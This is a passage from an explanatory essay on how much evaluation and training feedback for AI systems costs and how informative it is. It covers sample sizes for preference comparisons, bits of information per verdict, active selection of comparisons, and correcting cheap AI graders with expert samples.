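This is a striking result for one video per surgeon, and other studies have found similar ones. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures* (Grüter, Van Lieshout and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 55 studies of rating keyhole surgery from video. Twelve compared the ratings with patients' results, and 11 of those found that better ratings went with better results. A 2020 study of 17 surgeons linked differences in skill to more than a quarter of the variation in complication rates, according to *Evolution of the digital operating room*.

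The ratings are more informative about surgeons than about single operations. Even among the bottom quarter of surgeons, about six patients in seven had no complications, so predicting a complication from a low rating would usually be wrong. The raters could identify the weaker surgeons because ten or more people watched each video and the researchers had the results of many patients. A robot developer can use the same approach to compare policies, but not to decide whether a particular repair is safe.

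Judging by real results also requires many cases when failures are rare. In a 2021 study of 37,074 patients, included in the review by Grüter and colleagues, wounds inside the body leaked in 0.27% of patients of the top-rated surgeons and 0.65% of patients of the lowest-rated. Researchers need about 5,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Some results also take a long time to arrive. Another study in the review followed patients' weight for a year.

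These studies probably show human judgment at its best. Surgeons often choose which video to send in, and *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* warns that this may have raised the scores in its study of 27 surgeons. Raters may also need a lot of preparation. For *Video Grading of Pancreatic Anastomoses During Robotic Pancreatoduodenectomy*, one grader trained for ten days at a specialist hospital. A planned study of heart surgery, *Novel Assessments of Technical and Nontechnical Cardiac Surgery Quality*, requires raters to reach 70% agreement with the researchers' ratings before taking part.

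### Measuring instead of judging

Some physical results need almost no human judgment, because an instrument can measure them. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published tests of proteins that its GPT-6 models had helped design. Such proteins are useful in medicine if they bind (stick) to a particular target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cell. Nobody can reliably tell by looking at a design whether the protein will bind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding for all five targets in the first experiment.

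凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that the laboratory tested 322 designs and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialized models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. The 95% interval, calculated by the same method as for the robot trials, is about 8% to 15%. It is much narrower than the interval for 20 robot trials because the sample is much larger.

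The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported that 19% of the model's designs bound to their targets. That rate is above GPT-6.2's interval, but a fair comparison would need the same targets and the same laboratory test. People still have to decide whether two measurements are comparable, even when instruments remove disagreement over what was measured.

They also have to decide what to count. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that proteins designed by its Claude models had bound to 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). This result counts targets rather than designs, so it is not directly comparable with the 10.9% figure. If each design independently has a 10.9% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 designs for one target has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds.

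Laboratory tests also take time. Someone has to make each protein before an instrument can measure it, and a developer who wants a model to learn from the results has to wait for one round to finish before starting the next. OpenAI and the biosecurity firm Red Queen Bio worked in rounds like this when they tested GPT-5 on a method for copying DNA, as dig.watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology* describes. If a round takes a week, a laboratory can fit in about 50 a year, however many designs it tests in each. A protein that binds to its target in a dish may still do nothing useful in a patient, and finding out takes a clinical trial.

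## How much feedback a budget buys

Twenty robot trials can leave a success rate uncertain by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction, and a small number of human comparisons between two models is also imprecise. How many comparisons a developer needs depends mostly on how small a difference they want to detect.

Suppose people prefer a new model's work to the old model's on 55% of tasks, a margin of 0.05 over an even split. The developer sees only the result of n comparisons, which varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. By the usual 5% standard, the developer counts a difference as real only if the result is at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. To get such a result 80% of the time (80% "power"), the true margin, d, has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.8 in all:

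d = 2.8 × 0.5 / √n

Solving for n gives

n = 1.96 / d²

For a margin of 0.05, n is 784. (The 1.96 here is 1.4 squared and matches the earlier 1.96 only by coincidence.) The table uses one minute per comparison for short texts, and GDPval's averages of 109 minutes and $86 per comparison for professional work.

| True win rate | Comparisons | Time at 1 minute | Time at 109 minutes | Cost at $86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
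| 70% | 49 | 49 minutes | 89 hours | $4,200 |
| 60% | 196 | 3.3 hours | 356 hours | $16,900 |
| 55% | 784 | 13 hours | 1,420 hours | $67,400 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 82 hours | 8,900 hours | $421,000 |

In a day, two people could detect a 55% win rate on short texts, but the same test on professional work would take one person about 36 working weeks.

### When the judges make mistakes

These figures are enough if the developer wants to know only which model people prefer, because any mistakes people make are already part of the 55%. A developer who wants to know which model's work is really better needs more comparisons. If the new model's work is better on a share 1/2 + d of tasks, and judges are right with probability p, they will pick the new model with probability

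p(1/2 + d) + (1 − p)(1/2 − d) = 1/2 + (2p − 1)d

If judges are right with probability p, their mistakes multiply the margin by 2p − 1, so the number of comparisons needed is multiplied by 1/(2p − 1)². Judges who are right 82% of the time shrink a margin of 0.05 to 0.032. The developer then needs about 2.4 times as many comparisons, or 1,914, which would cost about $165,000 at $86 each.

Developers can calculate this multiplier from kappa without estimating accuracy. When two judges choose between two options, make independent mistakes and would agree half the time by chance, kappa equals (2p − 1)², so the multiplier is 1/kappa. The experts who compared research reports had a kappa of 0.43, which implies they would need about 2.3 times as many comparisons as perfect judges.

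The calculation also assumes that:

- The tasks are a random sample of the work the developer cares about.
- Each comparison is independent of the others.
- The developer fixes the number in advance and doesn't stop as soon as the result looks good.
- Judges always pick a winner.
- The judges' mistakes don't favor either model.

Comparisons are often not independent. GDPval collected 1,980 comparisons for each model, enough to detect a win rate of about 53% if they were all independent. But they covered only 220 tasks, with nine comparisons for each. If all nine always came out the same way, the test would be only as informative as 220 independent comparisons, and the smallest win rate it could reliably detect would be about 59%. The actual threshold is somewhere between these two figures.

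### Why many human evaluations are too small

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) estimated how large the margins are in practice. Lee requires 90% power instead of 80%, which raises the number of comparisons needed by about a third, to 2.63/d².

The main data come from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers to questions they have asked. Lee found 34 pairs of models with at least 200 clear verdicts each. In the median pair, people preferred the better model 82% of the time, a margin of 0.32 above an even split. Detecting a difference that large takes 26 comparisons. But six of the 34 pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, and the typical pair in that group needed about 500 comparisons.

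Pairs with a clear winner also tend to get more votes, so close contests may be more common than this sample suggests. The margin is presumably often small when a developer compares this month's model with last month's.

People also declare more ties when models are close. The median tie rate was 11% for all pairs and 21% for close ones. At the higher rate, getting 784 clear verdicts takes about 990 comparisons.

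Close contests also occur outside chat. Lee found margins of 0.10 or less in 14% of comparisons between image generators and 41% of comparisons between models that write code, even though the judges of the code could see it run. The typical close contest in each set needed more than a thousand judgments. Some of these contests probably look close only by chance, because Lee included comparisons with as few as 10 judgments. A model that people prefer 70% of the time would win four, five or six out of ten judgments about a third of the time, and the comparison would then count as close.

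Evaluations with too few judgments can mislead in two ways. With 100 comparisons and a true win rate of 55%, a developer has only a 17% chance of detecting the difference. A developer who detects no difference may wrongly conclude that the models are equally good. If the developer detects a difference in the right direction, the observed win rate must be about 60% or more, which exaggerates the improvement.

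Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate how many the full test will need. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, which implies a full test of about 731 comparisons. But the 95% interval for that win rate is about 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 70%, 66 comparisons would be enough, but if it is 50%, no number would be, because there is no difference to detect. A small pilot can rule out a very large difference, but it is too small to estimate the size of the full test precisely.

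Lee also argues that carefully chosen prompts make differences easier to detect, and compares Chatbot Arena with MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of prompts. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. That supports the argument, but the median margin was slightly smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Chatbot Arena (0.321). With only 15 pairs on MT-Bench, neither result is very reliable.

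### What the same money buys for training

Training on human preferences has used far more judgments than a single test needs. In 2022, Bai and colleagues collected about 162,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness combined. At one minute each, these would take 2,700 hours. Professionals working at GDPval's speed could make about 1,500 judgments in that time. The same budget would buy even fewer professional judgments, because professionals cost more per hour. At the total of 8 cents per judgment that Gienapp and colleagues paid, 162,000 comparisons would cost about $13,000, enough for 151 professional reviews.

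Collecting 162,000 professional reviews would cost about $14 million. A large AI company could afford that, but about 150 professionals would have to work on it full-time for a year. The models would change many times during that year, so the judgments would be about work that newer models no longer produce.

A developer may not need that many judgments. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained each simulated robot with 700 comparisons, which would cost about $60,000 at $86 each. But those comparisons were between clips of one or two seconds, so each one gave feedback on a few movements, whereas a verdict on a day of work covers everything the agent did that day.

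### How little one verdict reveals

Information theory gives an upper limit on how much a verdict can teach. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability s, a perfectly accurate pass-or-fail verdict gives

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

bits on average. As the essay *bits per sample* explains, this is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that almost always fails learns very little from being told that it has failed again.

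The judge's mistakes reduce the information further. A judge who is right with probability p gives H(v) − H(p) bits, where v is the share of attempts the judge passes.

| Agent's success rate | Bits per verdict, perfect judge | Bits per verdict, judge right 82% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

At a 10% success rate, eight verdicts from the second judge provide about as much information as one perfectly accurate verdict on a contest with two equally likely outcomes.

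Longer attempts don't raise these limits. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a model learning to predict text gets about three bits of information from each token. An agent that writes a million tokens before getting a pass-or-fail verdict learns at most one bit from all of them. Scores for partial success can provide more information, though it isn't clear how much more a model could use.

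One bit is also too little to locate a mistake. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on this problem, cites software agents that averaged about 64 turns per task. If one turn out of 64 ruined an attempt, identifying it takes six bits, because 64 is 2 to the sixth power. A standard training method assigns the same blame to every turn, even the dozens of correct ones after a wrong command on turn 3.

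Training deals with this by averaging over many attempts, since a harmful action turns up more often in failures than in successes. To detect that one habit lowers an agent's success rate from 50% to 45%, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power, a developer needs about 1,560 attempts with the habit and 1,560 without it. At $86 per verdict, judging them all costs about $268,000.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, trained a small language model to do household chores in a text simulation, using only the final result of each attempt as feedback. The model reached a 77% success rate on tasks that take at most four steps, but only 54% on tasks that take more than seven. When it took the same action in the same situation in several attempts, training sometimes rewarded the action in some attempts and penalized it in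 others. At the peak, this happened to over 40% of such actions.

Between 39% and 47% of attempts finished part of the task but earned no reward. When Wang and colleagues also rewarded milestones, such as picking up the right object, success on the longer tasks rose to 93%. The simulation detects these milestones automatically, but in a research project someone would usually have to judge whether the agent had reached one.

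People can look for the decisive mistake in a failed attempt. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts examined 184 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to find the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success. The experts spent 84 hours, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automatic method at the time found the right step 14.2% of the time.

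Paying experts for an extra half hour to locate a mistake may well be worthwhile after a review of nearly two hours, because the location can contain several times as much information as the verdict. But the experts were reviewing attempts to answer questions, mostly by searching the web. Finding the decisive mistake in a week of engineering would presumably take much longer.

### Why training can still work

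*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, gives the best reply to this pessimism. Language models often improve a great deal within ten training steps of reinforcement learning, which should be impossible if only the number of bits mattered. The proposed explanation is that a verdict provides very little information but all of it concerns success, whereas most of the huge amount of information from predicting text has little to do with succeeding at the task. A model that already knows almost everything it needs may require only a few relevant bits.

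The reply is convincing for tasks that a computer can check, which is where its evidence comes from, but less convincing for human verdicts on long work. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 512 attempts in each training step. Professional reviews of the 5,120 attempts in ten such steps would cost about $440,000. The full training run had 5.3 million attempts, and reviewing them all would cost about $456 million.

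The blog post also assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants. If reviewers are wrong 18% of the time, some of the few bits of feedback are false. If reviewers all miss the same fault, training optimizes the model for the wrong goal.

### Choosing what to judge

Using a reward model to score unreviewed attempts assumes that it has learned what makes work good, not features that happen to match the judges' choices. Such chance matches are more likely when there are few judgments. A feature unrelated to quality has about a 0.7% chance of matching at least 60% of 151 comparisons, so about seven of 1,000 such features would look useful. With 15,000 comparisons, almost certainly none would.

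A developer can also ask people only about the comparisons that should teach the reward model most. Asghari, Chute and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind with short answers to varied prompts in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). Their language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A hundred small variations of the reward model then predicted which answer in each pair a person would prefer, and the system asked about the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

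This system needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary training on 200,000. Some of the gain came from updating the models after every 64 choices instead of collecting them all first. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million choices would match ordinary training on a billion, a 1,000-fold gain.

A larger AI model trained on human preferences made all the choices in place of people, and it also scored the final results. People get tired and change their minds, and they may be slow to judge the pairs that are most informative for a reward model. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a simpler method to choose which clips to ask about, and it sometimes did worse than choosing clips at random.

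Asghari and colleagues leave agents to future work. Generating 16 short answers costs almost nothing, but running 16 day-long attempts and judging only two can be expensive. Even if the tenfold saving did carry over to agents, it would cut 162,000 comparisons to 16,200, which would still cost about $1.4 million at professional rates.

Choosing which prompts people judge is less useful for testing than for training. Lee tried spending most of a budget on the kinds of prompt that seemed to separate two models best. On Chatbot Arena this didn't help, because no kind of prompt was much more informative than the others. On MT-Bench it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%. Picking the most informative tasks also means the sample is no longer random, so the win rate on those tasks isn't the win rate on ordinary work.

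### One judge on many items, or several on a few

Three judges who are each right 82% of the time and make independent mistakes provide 0.65 bits of information if they all judge the same evenly matched item, and 0.96 bits in total if each judges a different one. This supports Stiennon and colleagues' decision to collect one label for most of their comparisons. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), in which crowdworkers judged explanations of what parts of an AI model respond to, also found that one or two judges per item gave the most accurate results for most budgets.

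Extra judges make more sense when each task is expensive to produce. In GDPval, a professional's version of each task cost $361 in wages, while a judgment cost $86. If judges are right 82% of the time and each model does better work on half the tasks, the best number of judges per task is two or three. For the same precision, using three judges per task costs about 16% less in total than using one, because the developer needs fewer new tasks. If the developer already has plenty of tasks, one judge per task is better.

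For a collection of toxicity ratings, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behavior across items raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20. But spreading a small budget over many judges can make results worse. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), which estimates how reliable each judge is, found that adding judges improved rankings when there were plenty of comparisons but made them worse when there were few, because each judge then made too few for a good estimate.

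### Correcting a cheap grader

Developers can also let an AI grader score everything and pay experts to check a small random sample. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the sample to estimate the grader's average error, then subtracts that error from the grader's overall score:

estimated success rate = grader's pass rate on all the work − (grader's pass rate on the sample − experts' pass rate on the sample)

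For example, an AI grader scores 10,000 attempts and passes 48%. Experts then review another 200 attempts, randomly chosen from the same kind of work, at a cost of $17,200. The grader passes 96 of the 200 (48%) and the experts pass 80 (40%). The grader is too lenient by 8 percentage points, so the corrected success rate for the 10,000 attempts is 40%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. If v is the grader's pass rate, s the true success rate and e the share of attempts on which the grader is wrong, the variance is

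v(1 − v)/10,000 + (e − (v − s)²)/200

In the example, the grader wrongly passes 24 of the 200 attempts and wrongly fails 8, so e is 0.16. The variance is about 0.00079, which gives a 95% margin of error of 5.5 percentage points. Nearly all of the variance comes from the second term, so grading another 10,000 attempts would hardly reduce it.

The table compares this grader with a better one and a worse one. All three cases use a true success rate of 40% and 200 expert reviews. The last column shows how many expert reviews would be needed for the same precision without a grader.

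| Grader | Good work passed | Bad work passed | Margin of error | Equivalent expert reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 6.8 points | 200 |
| Poor | 70% | 30% | 7.6 points | 159 |
| Fair | 90% | 20% | 5.5 points | 303 |
| Good | 95% | 5% | 3.2 points | 877 |

With the good grader, each expert review is as informative as more than four reviews without a grader. The poor grader is worse than none because its errors add more noise than its scores remove. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that a related method's corrected result is more precise than human review alone only if the grader is accurate enough. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) shows how to choose the share of work experts should check, based on how much cheaper the grader is and how large its errors are compared with the variation in expert verdicts.

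Prediction-powered inference corrects averages, so it is well suited to testing, but it can't correct the scores of individual attempts, which training uses. In the example, a developer learns that the grader passes too much work but not which of the 4,800 passes are wrong. The developer also needs a new sample as training changes the model.

### Errors that every judge shares

All these methods rely on human verdicts being right on average. When judges share a mistake, a larger budget can make the developer more confident in a false result. Suppose the old model's work is better on 55% of tasks, including 12% where the new model's work is worse only because of a serious fault that no judge notices. Judges who are otherwise perfect will prefer the old model on only 43% of tasks. With 784 comparisons, the developer has about a 97% chance of concluding that the new model is better.

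Lee gives a formula for a milder form of the problem, in which verdicts are correlated. If any two verdicts have a correlation of ρ, then n of them are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.001, matching 784 independent verdicts takes about 3,600, and no number of verdicts is worth more than 1,000. With a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 100.

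Lee found almost no correlation between Chatbot Arena verdicts on the same prompt. But nearly every prompt appeared only once for each pair of models, so there was almost nothing to correlate. The check also can't detect a preference judges show on every prompt, such as favoring long answers.

A reward model trained on the judges' verdicts also learns the preference they share. If the verdicts are consistent, the model soon predicts them confidently, and a system that requests judgments only on uncertain comparisons will stop requesting them on the ones that every judge gets wrong. Adding judges doesn't help if they miss the same fault.

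Prediction-powered inference removes only the errors that the grader makes and the experts don't. If the true success rate is 40% but the experts pass all the good work and a tenth of the bad work, the corrected rate will settle at 46%. Buying more expert reviews would only narrow the margin of error around 46%.
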